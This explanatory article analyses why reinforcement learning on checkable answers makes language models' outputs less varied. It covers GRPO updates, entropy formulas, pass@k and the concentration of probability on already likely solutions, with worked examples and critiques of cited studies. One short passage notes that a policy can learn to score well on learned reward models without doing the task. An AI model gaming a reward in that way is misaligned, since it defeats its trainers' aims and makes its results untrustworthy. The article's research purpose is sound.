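# Entropy Collapse and the Amplification of Already Probable Outputs in Reinforcement Learning of Language Models

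## How reinforcement learning on checkable answers works, and how variety is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Language models trained this way on problems whose answers a program can check usually become more accurate, but their answers also tend to become more alike. In the extreme form, which researchers call entropy collapse, the model's uncertainty about each next word falls so far that repeated attempts at a problem hardly differ. Many studies find that probability concentrates on outputs the model already favoured before this training.

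A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and software draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a model and a prompt together define a distribution over all possible outputs. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows one output drawn from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model that had only learned to continue text. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the output names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling deadline and a 2009 calendar entry, though another draw would probably have moved on to different topics.

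Papers on reinforcement learning call this distribution the policy. The base model is the policy before the reinforcement learning in question, and the probability it gives to an output is that output's prior probability. A "base model" in this sense may already have had training beyond pretraining. For mathematics, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started from raw pretrained models, but for code they started mostly from models already tuned to follow instructions.

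*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and used the method as a last training stage, after training on example answers and on preferences between answers. A program called a verifier checks each output and returns 1 or 0. It runs tests on code and compares final answers in mathematics. Under the grading rule in the evaluation section of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the program reads the boxed answer, rounds numbers where needed, parses expressions with an algebra package and checks for equality with the known solution. A related model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned only from rule-based rewards for accuracy and format, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Its developers avoided learned reward models because a policy can learn to score well on them without doing the task.

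Checking only the final answer leaves the reasoning unchecked. An output with a bad argument gets a reward of 1 if its answer is correct by luck, and so does an output with a sound argument and three paragraphs of unnecessary introduction.

### One update on one prompt

Most studies in this field use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a version of an older method that uses fewer computing resources. The older method needed a second large model to predict rewards. GRPO instead samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares each output's reward with the group's average.

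Take one mathematics problem and eight sampled attempts, or rollouts. The verifier passes two and fails six. The group mean is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation of eight such marks is √(2 × 6)/8 ≈ 0.433. Each rollout then receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

With two successes in eight attempts, each success gets a value of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update raises the probability of each success and lowers that of each failure in proportion to the size of these values. The eight values sum to zero, since 2 × 1.73 = 6 × 0.58 up to rounding. If only one attempt in eight had succeeded, it would have received +2.65, so the update reinforces a success more strongly on a hard problem than on an easy one.

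In this basic version, every token of a rollout gets the same advantage, so the step that solved the problem and the phrase "let us begin" both get +1.73.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, the whole update for a prompt equals the standard deviation of the rewards times the difference between the average direction that favours the correct rollouts and the average direction that favours the incorrect ones. The standard deviation is 0.433 when two of eight rollouts are correct, peaks at 0.5 when four are, and is zero when the rollouts are all correct or all incorrect. A prompt the model always or never solves therefore produces no update. From measured solve rates on 215,608 problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all incorrect.

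Behind GRPO stands the policy-gradient formula. Write π(y | x) for the probability the policy gives to output y on prompt x, R(x, y) for the reward, and J for the average reward. Then

∇J = E[ R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters and E is an average over training prompts and over outputs drawn from the policy itself. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of y fastest. Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the average unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy, which is why GRPO can subtract the group mean. (Dividing by the standard deviation is another matter. It changes how much weight hard and easy prompts get, and a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves it out.)

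The average is taken over the policy's own samples, so each output is weighted by its current probability. A correct output with probability 0.2 is sampled forty times as often as one with probability 0.005, and an output that is never sampled contributes nothing. With eight rollouts, the chance of sampling a solution of probability 0.01 at least once is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, put the practical threshold for a solution's probability near one over the number of rollouts; solutions far below it get almost no signal.

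So training directly reinforces only the outputs that the policy samples. But because all outputs share the same parameters, an unsampled solution that resembles a rewarded one may well become more probable too.

### Logits, and two brakes on the update

The network does not produce probabilities straight away. It gives each token a raw score, the logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

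p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Suppose three tokens have logits 2.0, 0.75 and 0.05, which give them probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. If an update adds 1 to only the first logit, the probabilities become 0.86, 0.09 and 0.05. The second and third tokens each lose more than half their probability, even though their logits are unchanged, because the probabilities must add up to one.

Trainers often add a KL penalty to discourage the policy from moving far from a reference model, usually the base model. The penalty is a coefficient times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, averaged over the policy's own outputs. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows when the policy gives high probability to outputs that had low probability under the reference model. *DeepSeekMath*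 used a coefficient of 0.04. Many later papers drop the penalty. Yue and colleagues removed it for their main comparison of algorithms, and Lochab and colleagues set it to zero throughout.

Clipping limits the incentive to change the policy in a single update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to allow several optimization steps on one batch of samples without wrecking the policy. The method tracks the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability when the batch was drawn. Once that ratio has moved past a set range in the direction the advantage favours, typically below 0.8 or above 1.2, moving it further no longer improves the objective. For example, if a token in a successful rollout starts at probability 0.5, raising it to 0.6 improves the objective, but raising it further does not. The ratio can still move beyond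 the range, and clipping has no effect on the first step after sampling, when every ratio is exactly 1. On seven simulated robotics tasks, the clipped method scored 0.82 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The best version with a KL penalty scored 0.74, and the version with neither clipping nor a penalty scored −0.39.

### Entropy and pass@k

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For probabilities p(1), p(2) and so on it is

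H = −Σ p(i) log p(i)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The distribution 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 has an entropy of 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats. Three equally likely tokens would give 1.10, the maximum for three options, and a certain outcome would give 0. After the update in the softmax example, the probabilities are about 0.86, 0.09 and 0.05, and the entropy falls to 0.48. The exponential of the entropy is the effective number of options, which is about 2.2 before that update and 1.6 after it.

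Training logs usually include token entropy, which is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution averaged over the positions in the sampled outputs. Measuring it takes little extra compute because training already produces the probabilities.

Pass@k asks something more practical: if the model gets k attempts at a problem, how likely is at least one of them to be correct? Drawing exactly k samples and looking gives a noisy answer. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead drew a larger number n (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones and computed

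pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of possible k-sample draws that miss every correct output. For the eight rollouts above, with n = 8, c = 2 and k = 4, it is 15/70, and pass@4 comes to 0.79. The tempting shortcut is to plug the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives 0.68 here. That shortcut is biased. The curve bends downward in p, so random error in the estimated rate pulls the average result too low.

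The gap between pass@1 and pass@k can be very large. Chen and colleagues found that Codex, a code model, solved 28.8% of their problems with a single sample and 70.2% with 100 samples per problem. They also varied the sampling temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax, so higher values flatten the distribution. For one of their smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. More varied samples hurt performance when only one attempt counts but help when many do. Researchers therefore use pass@k at large k to measure coverage, the share of problems a model can solve at all within a given number of attempts. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook their trained versions on this measure. It needs some care on mathematics problems, because a model with hundreds of attempts can also guess the right number.

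### Three things called diversity

Papers on this subject use "diversity" to mean at least three quantities, and treating a result about one as a result about another leads to faulty arguments.

Variety in a model's outputs can mean three things, which can be illustrated with the problem of adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The first is uncertainty about the next token, which token entropy measures. After "The sum", for example, the model might strongly favor "is" or spread its probability across "is", "of" and "equals". The second is the variety of final answers across samples, such as 5050 in most and 5000 or 5151 in a few. The third is the number of solution modes, meaning the distinct strategies among the correct outputs. A solver can pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, apply the formula n(n + 1)/2, or add term by term. All of these strategies give 5050, and each can be worded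 in many ways.

Successful training often reduces variety in final answers. A model that always gives the correct answer, 5050, has no such variety left, and that is not a problem. "Mode collapse" here means the loss of solution modes, in which probability concentrates on only a few strategies among the correct outputs.

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, make the separation exact. For a given prompt, with p₊ the chance of a correct output and p₋ the chance of an incorrect one,

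total entropy = entropy of right-versus-wrong + p₊ × entropy among correct outputs + p₋ × entropy among incorrect outputs

Total entropy here means the entropy of the distribution over complete outputs, not the per-token average in the training logs. It can fall because the model makes fewer errors, because its correct outputs become less varied, or both. The variety among correct outputs with valid reasoning includes both differences between strategies and differences in wording within a strategy.

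Experiments by Lochab and colleagues suggest that a model can lose almost all of its token-level uncertainty and still keep most of its solution strategies. They trained two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 with six algorithms and estimated the effective number of solution modes before and after training. One algorithm, GTPO, drove token entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. The smaller model trained with GTPO still kept 83.7% of the base model's effective number of modes, and its accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 48.6% to 61.0%. With ordinary GRPO, the model of the same size kept 94.2%. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because these are single runs in one model family and another model judged whether the reasoning was valid. Lochab and colleagues also point to earlier work in which a model stays uncertain from token to token but settles on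 a narrow set of solutions.

None of these measures explains why a particular pattern remains after training. Yue and colleagues print two correct answers from Qwen2.5-7B before reinforcement learning, to two different competition problems, and both open with the words "To solve this problem, we". The phrase is probably an incidental pattern, meaning a feature of the output that does not itself change the chance of reward. In a successful rollout, GRPO still gives it the same positive advantage as the decisive step. After training, the phrase might open nearly every answer, appear about as often as before, or disappear. If it remains, its presence alone does not show whether it survived because it helped or because it was already common.

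## Why entropy falls during training

Without a countermeasure, RLVR lowers token entropy quickly. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code. They used no KL penalty or other term to keep entropy up. In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and then kept declining towards zero. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy.

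The reward explains only part of the fall in entropy. To maximise the reward, a model has to stop producing wrong answers, which removes some entropy. But it does not have to settle on one correct output, because the verifier returns 1 for any correct output. The rest of the fall comes from how an update moves probability between tokens.

### The covariance rule

Take one position, with token probabilities p(i) and logits z(i), and let an update change each logit by a small amount Δz(i). Only differences between logits matter to the softmax, so a token gains probability if its logit rises by more than the average:

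Δp(i) ≈ p(i) × (Δz(i) − m), where m = Σ p(j) Δz(j)

The entropy H then changes by about −Σ Δp(i) log p(i). (The derivative has one more term, −Σ Δp(i), which is zero because the probabilities still add up to one.) Putting the first expression into the second gives

ΔH ≈ −Σ p(i) log p(i) × (Δz(i) − m) = −Cov(log p, Δz)

Here Cov is the covariance over tokens, weighted by their probabilities. It is positive when the two quantities tend to be high together. So entropy falls when the logits of likely tokens rise more than those of unlikely tokens, and rises in the opposite case. Cui and colleagues, adapting a derivation by Jiacai Liu, prove this for a policy in which every context has its own logits. In a real network all contexts share parameters, so an update for one context also changes the logits in others. The formula still applies to the resulting logit changes, but those changes are harder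 to predict from the rewards.

Adding 0.5 to the likely token's logit in the distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) turns it into (0.79, 0.14, 0.07), and the entropy drops from 0.80 to 0.64 nats. The formula predicts 0.65. Adding 0.5 to the rarest token's logit instead gives (0.66, 0.19, 0.15) and raises the entropy to 0.88, as the formula predicts. Subtracting 0.5 reverses the direction both times:

| Token | Entropy after rewarding it (logit +0.5) | Entropy after penalising it (logit −0.5) |
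| --- | --- | --- |
| Likely (0.7) | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Unlikely (0.1) | 0.88 | 0.73 |

Entropy therefore falls when training rewards a likely token or penalises an unlikely one, and rises in the other two cases.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, work out where "likely" begins. If an update changes only the logit of token k, by an amount ε, then

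ΔH ≈ −ε p(k) × (H + log p(k))

The sign changes at p(k) = exp(−H). In the example this threshold is 0.45, so the token with probability 0.2 counts as unlikely even though it is twice as probable as the third. Since exp(H) is the effective number of options, the threshold is the probability each token would have if that many options were equally likely.

### Why the covariance is usually positive

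The next step is to replace the logit change with what the reward produces. Write π(a) for the probability of token a, A(a) for its advantage and η for the step size. Under the plain policy gradient, the logit of token a changes by η π(a) A(a), because a token that the policy samples more often receives more updates. This gives

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π, πA)

The natural policy gradient is a variant that measures a step by how far it moves the distribution, not by how far it moves the parameters. It drops the factor π from the logit change:

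ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π, A)

Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the most likely one leads to a correct answer. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, the expected reward is 0.7. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the most likely token then has an advantage of +0.3 and the other two have −0.7 each. The covariance is positive in both the policy-gradient form (0.10) and the natural-gradient form (0.31), so entropy falls in both cases.

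When a model learns a new correct step, entropy rises before it falls. If only the rarest token leads to a correct answer, the covariances are −0.03 and −0.15, and entropy rises at first. Under the natural gradient, it peaks at 0.99 nats when the rare token's probability reaches 0.37, then falls towards zero as that probability approaches 1.

For entropy to fall from the very start, as it did in all 11 models, the likely choices have to be the better ones on average. For a competent base model they usually are. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, compared the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect outputs from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training, and the correct ones generally scored higher. With right-or-wrong rewards and GRPO's advantages, the natural-gradient covariance over whole outputs reduces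 to exactly this gap, times a factor:

Cov(log π, A) = standard deviation of rewards × (mean log π of correct outputs − mean log π of incorrect outputs)

It has the same form as Bay and Yearick's expression for the GRPO update. Entropy keeps falling as long as the model succeeds on a prompt only some of the time and its correct outputs are the more probable ones.

Cui and colleagues measured the covariance while training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no clipping. It was large and positive early on, when entropy dropped fastest, and later shrank but stayed mostly positive. Covariance was higher on easy prompts than on hard ones, so much of the fall in entropy probably comes from problems that the model already solves fairly often. The plotted curves for covariance and entropy change have similar shapes, although they claim an exact match in the abstract. They also treated each whole output as a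 single action and divided its log-probability by its length, which differs from the token-level formula. The results therefore support the mechanism well but don't test it precisely.

Jin and colleagues found that after GRPO training, the probabilities of correct and incorrect outputs had both risen and the gap between them had narrowed. A narrower gap means a smaller covariance, which is consistent with what Cui and colleagues saw late in training. It also means that the trained model's confidence had become a poorer guide to whether it was right.

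### Rewarded tokens and penalised tokens

Jin and colleagues argue that entropy falls mainly because of tokens with positive advantages. Most sampled tokens are already likely. When one of them gets a positive advantage, the update raises its probability and lowers that of all the tokens the policy did not sample, so probability concentrates. A negative advantage takes probability from the likely token and spreads it over the rest.

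To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using only tokens with advantages of zero or more in one run and only tokens with advantages of zero or less in another. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with 64 samples per problem.

| Training signal | Final token entropy | Accuracy (%) | Pass@64 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | about 0.37 | 20.4 | 68.4 |
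| Both signs (GRPO, four updates per batch) | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Positive advantages only | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 |
| Negative advantages only | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 |

The run on negative advantages more than doubled both the model's accuracy and its entropy. So accuracy can rise substantially without token entropy falling.

The explanation from sampling frequency is incomplete, however, and the work of Wang and colleagues shows why. In a GRPO step on a sampled token k, the logits of the other tokens move as well, and the entropy change becomes

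ΔH ≈ −α × (S(k) − average of S), where S(k) = p(k) × (H + log p(k))

The average is weighted by the policy's own token probabilities, and α is the learning rate times the advantage, with a correction if the policy has changed since it drew the sample. With token probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, rewarding the most likely token lowers entropy by about 0.14α, while rewarding either of the others raises it by about 0.33α. The policy samples the most likely token seven times in ten, so the two effects cancel on average. Wang and colleagues prove that they always do when the policy learns from its own fresh samples. If every sampled token got the same positive advantage, entropy would not change on average, to first order, however often the likely tokens came up. For entropy to fall, the likely tokens must also receive higher advantages than the others.

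On any one prompt, raising the total probability of correct outputs is the same as lowering the total probability of incorrect ones, so the expected updates from successes and failures point in the same direction. The difference between 0.015 and 0.884 must therefore come from what the expected first-order update leaves out, such as the small number of samples, the repeated updates on one batch and clipping, or from the different weights that the two runs give to easy and hard prompts. Clipping may contribute. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that clipping updates with positive advantages lowers entropy and clipping updates with negative advantages raises it. Each of the two one-sided runs had only one of these kinds of clipping. But clipping cannot fully explain entropy collapse, because a run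 by Jin and colleagues with both signs and no clipping still ended at 0.067.

Wang and colleagues tested the four cases on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They restricted each update to tokens with one sign of S, which is positive when a token's probability is above the exp(−H) threshold. In successful outputs, entropy fell when they updated on only the likely tokens and rose when they updated on only the unlikely ones. In failed outputs, the directions reversed. The direction therefore depends on both the sign of the advantage and how likely the token is. A positive advantage lowers entropy on likely tokens, which make up most of a successful output.

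This version of the rule is also easier to use. As Wang and colleagues point out, the formula of Cui and colleagues requires the advantages of tokens that the policy never sampled, which most algorithms cannot estimate. S requires only the sampled token's probability and the entropy at its position, both of which training already computes. Several remedies build on the covariance result by restraining the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. They include Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, by Cui and colleagues, and the reweighting that Wang, Liu and colleagues propose in *Taming Extreme Tokens*.

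### Does accuracy cost entropy?

Cui and colleagues went further and claimed a fixed exchange rate between the two. With R for accuracy on the validation problems and H for token entropy, they fitted

R = −a exp(H) + b

to each run, where a and b are positive constants for a given model and dataset. The equation means that each reduction of the effective number of options per token by a fixed amount buys a fixed amount of accuracy. When H reaches zero there is nothing left to trade, and accuracy stops at b − a.

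With two fitted constants, the curve closely matched more than 200 data points, across model families and for both mathematics and code. On Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO and two other algorithms gave the same curve. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the constants changed smoothly with model size. In the most demanding test, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and predicted the next 200, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in code.

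A good fit does not show that lower entropy causes higher accuracy or is necessary for it. Entropy and accuracy both change quickly at the start of a run and then level off, so almost any smooth curve would fit the relationship between them fairly well. Once entropy is small, exp(H) is close to 1 + H, so data from the later part of a run cannot distinguish this exponential from a straight line. Cui and colleagues limit their claim to training without any intervention on entropy, and they note that projects with other starting models or off-policy data saw different entropy patterns.

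*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) repeats the formula, relying on the original fits. Jin and colleagues tested it by holding entropy near its starting value, using a bonus that switches on whenever entropy drops too low. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition test, still kept rising and ended at 34.0%, against 31.4% for the comparable run without the bonus. Over the five mathematics benchmarks, the two runs scored almost the same, at 45.4% with the bonus and 45.0% without it. This is clear evidence that the model could improve without losing entropy, though it only weakly suggests that high entropy helps.

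They also correlated entropy with accuracy on each benchmark. If models traded entropy for accuracy at a fixed rate, the correlation should be strongly negative on every benchmark. It was −0.89 on a coding benchmark, but +0.09 on MATH500 (500 competition-style mathematics problems), +0.42 on AIME 2024 and +0.63 on a test of instruction following. KL-Cov, one of the remedies Cui and colleagues proposed, also exceeded the supposed ceiling. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for an open-source training library, reports that average accuracy on Qwen2.5-32B was 52.2% with KL-Cov and 45.8% with plain GRPO. In the page's example, KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as the level at which the baseline plateaued. The relation Cui and colleagues found has not held up as a general law and is best read as a regularity of unmodified runs.

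### Separating errors, strategies and wording

If entropy can fall with or without a gain in accuracy, its level alone is a poor guide, and it becomes necessary to ask which variety has gone. Yu and colleagues built *Not All Entropy Is Equal* around this question. Besides separating correct from incorrect outputs, they separate correct answers with valid reasoning from lucky ones, and then divide the variety among the valid outputs:

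entropy of valid correct outputs = entropy of solution modes + average entropy within a mode

The within-mode entropy term covers every way two write-ups of the same strategy can differ, such as wording, layout and the order of minor steps.

The division matters because total entropy can fall when a model stops making errors or when it loses correct strategies. For example, a model might have 16 equally likely outputs for a problem, of which eight are wrong and eight are right, with the right ones made up of two strategies in four wordings each. Its total entropy is log 16, or 2.77 nats. If training removes the wrong outputs and keeps the rest equally likely, entropy falls to 2.08 nats, and the whole drop reflects learning. If entropy then falls to 0.69 nats, the model could have two equally likely outputs that are either both strategies in one wording each or one strategy in two wordings.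 Total entropy is the same in both cases, but in the second the model has lost one of its two strategies.

Token entropy can also fall because the mix of outputs changes. If it averages 0.4 in failed outputs and 0.2 in successful ones, raising the success rate from 25% to 75% lowers the overall average from 0.35 to 0.25, even if neither kind of output becomes less varied.

Measurements by Yu and colleagues suggest that this effect is real. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with six training objectives on the same 8,000 problems. Failed outputs had higher token entropy than successful ones at all 12 endpoints they display. Because failed outputs come mostly from harder problems, Yu and colleagues also compared failed and successful outputs to the same questions, using 40 to 57 questions at each endpoint. The ratio of failed to successful token entropy was still above one at every endpoint,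 and its confidence interval excluded one at 10 of the 12. The two exceptions were the GTPO runs, which had almost no token entropy left.

Among the six objectives, higher entropy did not consistently go with higher accuracy. On the 3B model, Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies and the best average accuracy, 27.8%, while KL-Cov preserved more entropy late in training and reached 23.4%. On the 7B model, KL-Cov had the highest accuracy, 35.7%. GTPO raised the 7B model's MATH500 score from 36.0% to 71.0% despite its near-zero entropy.

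This result needs some caution because noise alone could change the ranking. Each average gives equal weight to five benchmarks, two of which are AIME tests with 30 problems each, so solving one more AIME problem adds 3.3 points to that benchmark and 0.7 to the average. Each objective also had only one training run at each size. The 7B base model scored below the 3B base model on MATH500, 36.0% against 48.6%, which suggests that part of the 7B gain came from learning to present answers in the required form. The data rule out a close link between entropy and accuracy across objectives, but a weaker link could still exist.

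The covariance rule performed much better when tested. Yu and colleagues compared neighbouring checkpoints, computed the covariance over the full vocabulary from the actual logit changes, and used it to predict the change in entropy. The predicted direction was correct in 42 of 44 cases. Entropy mostly falls, so always predicting a decrease might also have scored well, which makes the predicted sizes more informative. Predicted and observed changes lay almost on a line with a slope of 0.993, and the median error was 12.7%. This confirms that the first-order calculation is accurate even across many training steps. It does not show what caused the logit changes, because they were inputs to the prediction.

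The same study found that sharpening was concentrated in fewer tokens in failed outputs than in successful ones. The tokens in roughly the top 1% by covariance made up 70% to 99% of all positive covariance in failed outputs, compared with 5% to 18% in successful outputs. The highest figures mean little because they come from GTPO, where ties in failed outputs expanded the top group to more than half of all tokens. Penalising an unlikely token also lowers entropy, so failures can contribute to the fall through a few tokens with large effects, which an explanation based only on rewarded tokens would miss.

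### Which falls are learning and which are loss

When entropy falls because failed outputs have become rarer, the model has learned something. Much of the early fall probably happens this way, since accuracy improves during the same few hundred steps. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training runs, reports that in some low-entropy runs the model had usefully concentrated probability on fewer outputs, while in a run where entropy stayed high, accuracy only fluctuated. It recommends interpreting entropy together with validation results.

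Falling entropy becomes harmful when the model loses distinct correct strategies. Every trained model for which Yu and colleagues could report the figure had fewer effective solution modes than its base model, although most of the reductions were modest. The 3B model retained between 83.7% and 99.9% of its effective modes, depending on the objective, and the 7B model retained between 85.9% and 96.2%. GTPO retained the smallest share at both sizes and also had the lowest coverage. Its pass@64 on MATH500 fell from 92.8% to 85.6% on the 3B model and from 94.8% to 89.6% on the 7B model, even though its single-answer accuracy rose. Across objectives, models that kept more modes also tended to have higher pass@64. Yu and colleagues rightly call this association exploratory, since it rests on six data points at one size and five at the other. All these figures come from one seed and one model family.

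A fall in entropy is most suspicious when it continues after accuracy has levelled off. Jin and colleagues varied how many times training updated the model on each batch. With one update per batch, entropy ended at 0.118, accuracy at 44.1% and pass@64 at 74.4%. With four updates, entropy ended at 0.018, accuracy at 45.0% and pass@64 at 71.3%. The extra updates removed most of the remaining entropy, but they raised accuracy by less than one point and lowered pass@64 by about three. Training on a narrow set of 616 similar problems had much the same effect: entropy ended at 0.024, accuracy at 45.1% and pass@64 at 69.6%. These are single runs on small benchmarks, but the results are what we would expect if late sharpening mostly narrows the range of correct outputs.

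Uniform wording is harder to classify. If the model keeps all its strategies but writes each in one standard way, it solves as many problems as before. Jin and colleagues found that the variety of word sequences in outputs tracked token entropy during training, with an average correlation of 0.88, so wording very likely becomes more uniform as entropy falls. But their measure mixes differences in wording with differences in strategy, and Yu and colleagues define the entropy within a mode without estimating it. Neither paper separately measures incidental patterns such as a stock opening phrase, which could spread to every output without changing accuracy or the number of strategies.

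## How the more probable of two correct solutions pulls ahead

The verifier gives every correct output the same reward, so the average reward on a prompt is the total probability of the correct outputs, and moving probability from one correct output to another doesn't change it. Lochab and colleagues point out that a policy therefore gets the maximum reward whether it always gives the same correct solution, splits its probability evenly over all correct solutions, or falls anywhere between the two.

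So the objective favours neither variety nor collapse. The updates determine which of these equally good policies training reaches, and they favour the solutions that were more probable at the start.

### The rate at which the gap widens

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out these updates for a very simple policy, a single softmax over complete outputs in which each output has its own logit. They follow the exact gradient of the average reward in continuous time, so there is no sampling noise. As with single tokens under the plain policy gradient, the logit of output i changes at the rate p(i) × a(i), its probability times its advantage (not divided by the standard deviation here).

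The denominator of the softmax is the same for every output, so it cancels in a ratio, and log(p(i)/p(j)) equals z(i) − z(j). Subtracting one logit's rate of change from the other's gives

d/dt log(p(i) / p(j)) = p(i) a(i) − p(j) a(j)

Now take two correct outputs, A and B, with a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. If P is the total probability of a correct output, both have the advantage 1 − P, and the equation becomes

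d/dt log(p(A) / p(B)) = (1 − P) × (p(A) − p(B))

The right-hand side is positive whenever A is more probable than B. Each sample of A moves A's logit as much as each sample of B moves B's, but the policy samples A more often.

(In their abstract, Sinha and colleagues describe the log-ratio as changing linearly with the difference in reward. That doesn't match their theorem. If it were true, the ratio between two equally rewarded outputs would never move.)

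### A worked example

Suppose A has a probability of 0.2, B has 0.1, and a single wrong output has the remaining 0.7. The log-ratio of A to B initially grows at a rate of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. We can calculate exactly how far it grows because two quantities in the equation stay constant as the probabilities change. The figures that follow are calculated from the equation and are not results from the paper.

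Two quantities stay constant. The first is the sum of the logits, because their rates of change, p(i) × a(i), add up to the average reward minus itself, which is zero. The second is exp(−z(B)) − exp(−z(A)). For any correct output, exp(−z) falls at the rate exp(−z) × p × (1 − P). Since p is exp(z) divided by the softmax denominator, this rate equals (1 − P) divided by that denominator, which is the same for A and B.

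If each logit starts as the logarithm of its probability, that difference is 10 − 5 = 5, and the product of the three exponentials is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.014. With R for the ratio of A to B, the two conditions combine into

(R − 1)³ (R + 1) / R² = 1.75 × P / (1 − P)

which gives the ratio at any level of accuracy:

| Accuracy P | Probability of A | Probability of B | Ratio A:B | Growth rate of the log-ratio |
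| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% (start) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.070 |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.14 | 2.4 | 0.105 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.15 | 5.0 | 0.060 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.07 | 14.2 | 0.009 |
| 99.9% | 0.98 | 0.02 | 42.8 | 0.001 |

B falls further behind A from the start, but its own probability rises to a peak of about 0.17, when accuracy is near 75%, before falling. Early on, A and B both gain probability from the wrong output. Once the wrong output has little probability left, A's probability can rise only if B's falls.

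Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would not change the ratios in the table. On a single prompt it multiplies every expected logit change by the same factor, so with small steps the policy follows the same path at a different speed.

The exact ratios also depend on the wrong outputs. If there are seven wrong outputs with a probability of 0.1 each, instead of one with 0.7, the ratio at 90% accuracy is about 19:1 instead of 5:1. The policy samples each wrong output less often, so its logit falls more slowly, and the logits of A and B have to rise further to reach the same accuracy. The example therefore illustrates the general process, but its numbers don't predict the ratios in a real model.

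### Is collapse inevitable?

Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under this objective. The worked example supports this claim when the two solutions start with unequal probabilities, gradients are exact and training time is unlimited. The difference between exp(−z(B)) and exp(−z(A)) stays at 5, so exp(z(B)) can never exceed 0.2, while exp(z(A)) grows without limit. The ratio of A's probability to B's therefore has no upper bound, and A's probability approaches 1.

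But A can take a very long time to pull far ahead of B. The factor 1 − P shrinks as accuracy improves, so the push that separates A from B weakens just when B has become vulnerable. In the equation's units of time, accuracy takes about 10 units to rise from 30% to 90%, about 50 to rise from 90% to 99%, and about 470 to rise from 99% to 99.9%. Late in training, the ratio of A's probability to B's grows roughly with the square root of time. Sinha and colleagues argue instead that the ratio grows exponentially, because its logarithm rises at a steady or increasing rate. That would require the advantage to stay high, but with a right-or-wrong reward it falls towards zero as the policy stops making mistakes.

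The size of the head start also matters a lot. If A starts at 0.155 and B at 0.145, the ratio of A to B rises from 1.07 to about 1.2 at 90% accuracy and about 1.5 at 99%, which few people would call a collapse. If A and B start exactly equal, they stay equal under the equation. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that only random initialisation or sampling noise breaks such ties, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the mechanism needs no noise.

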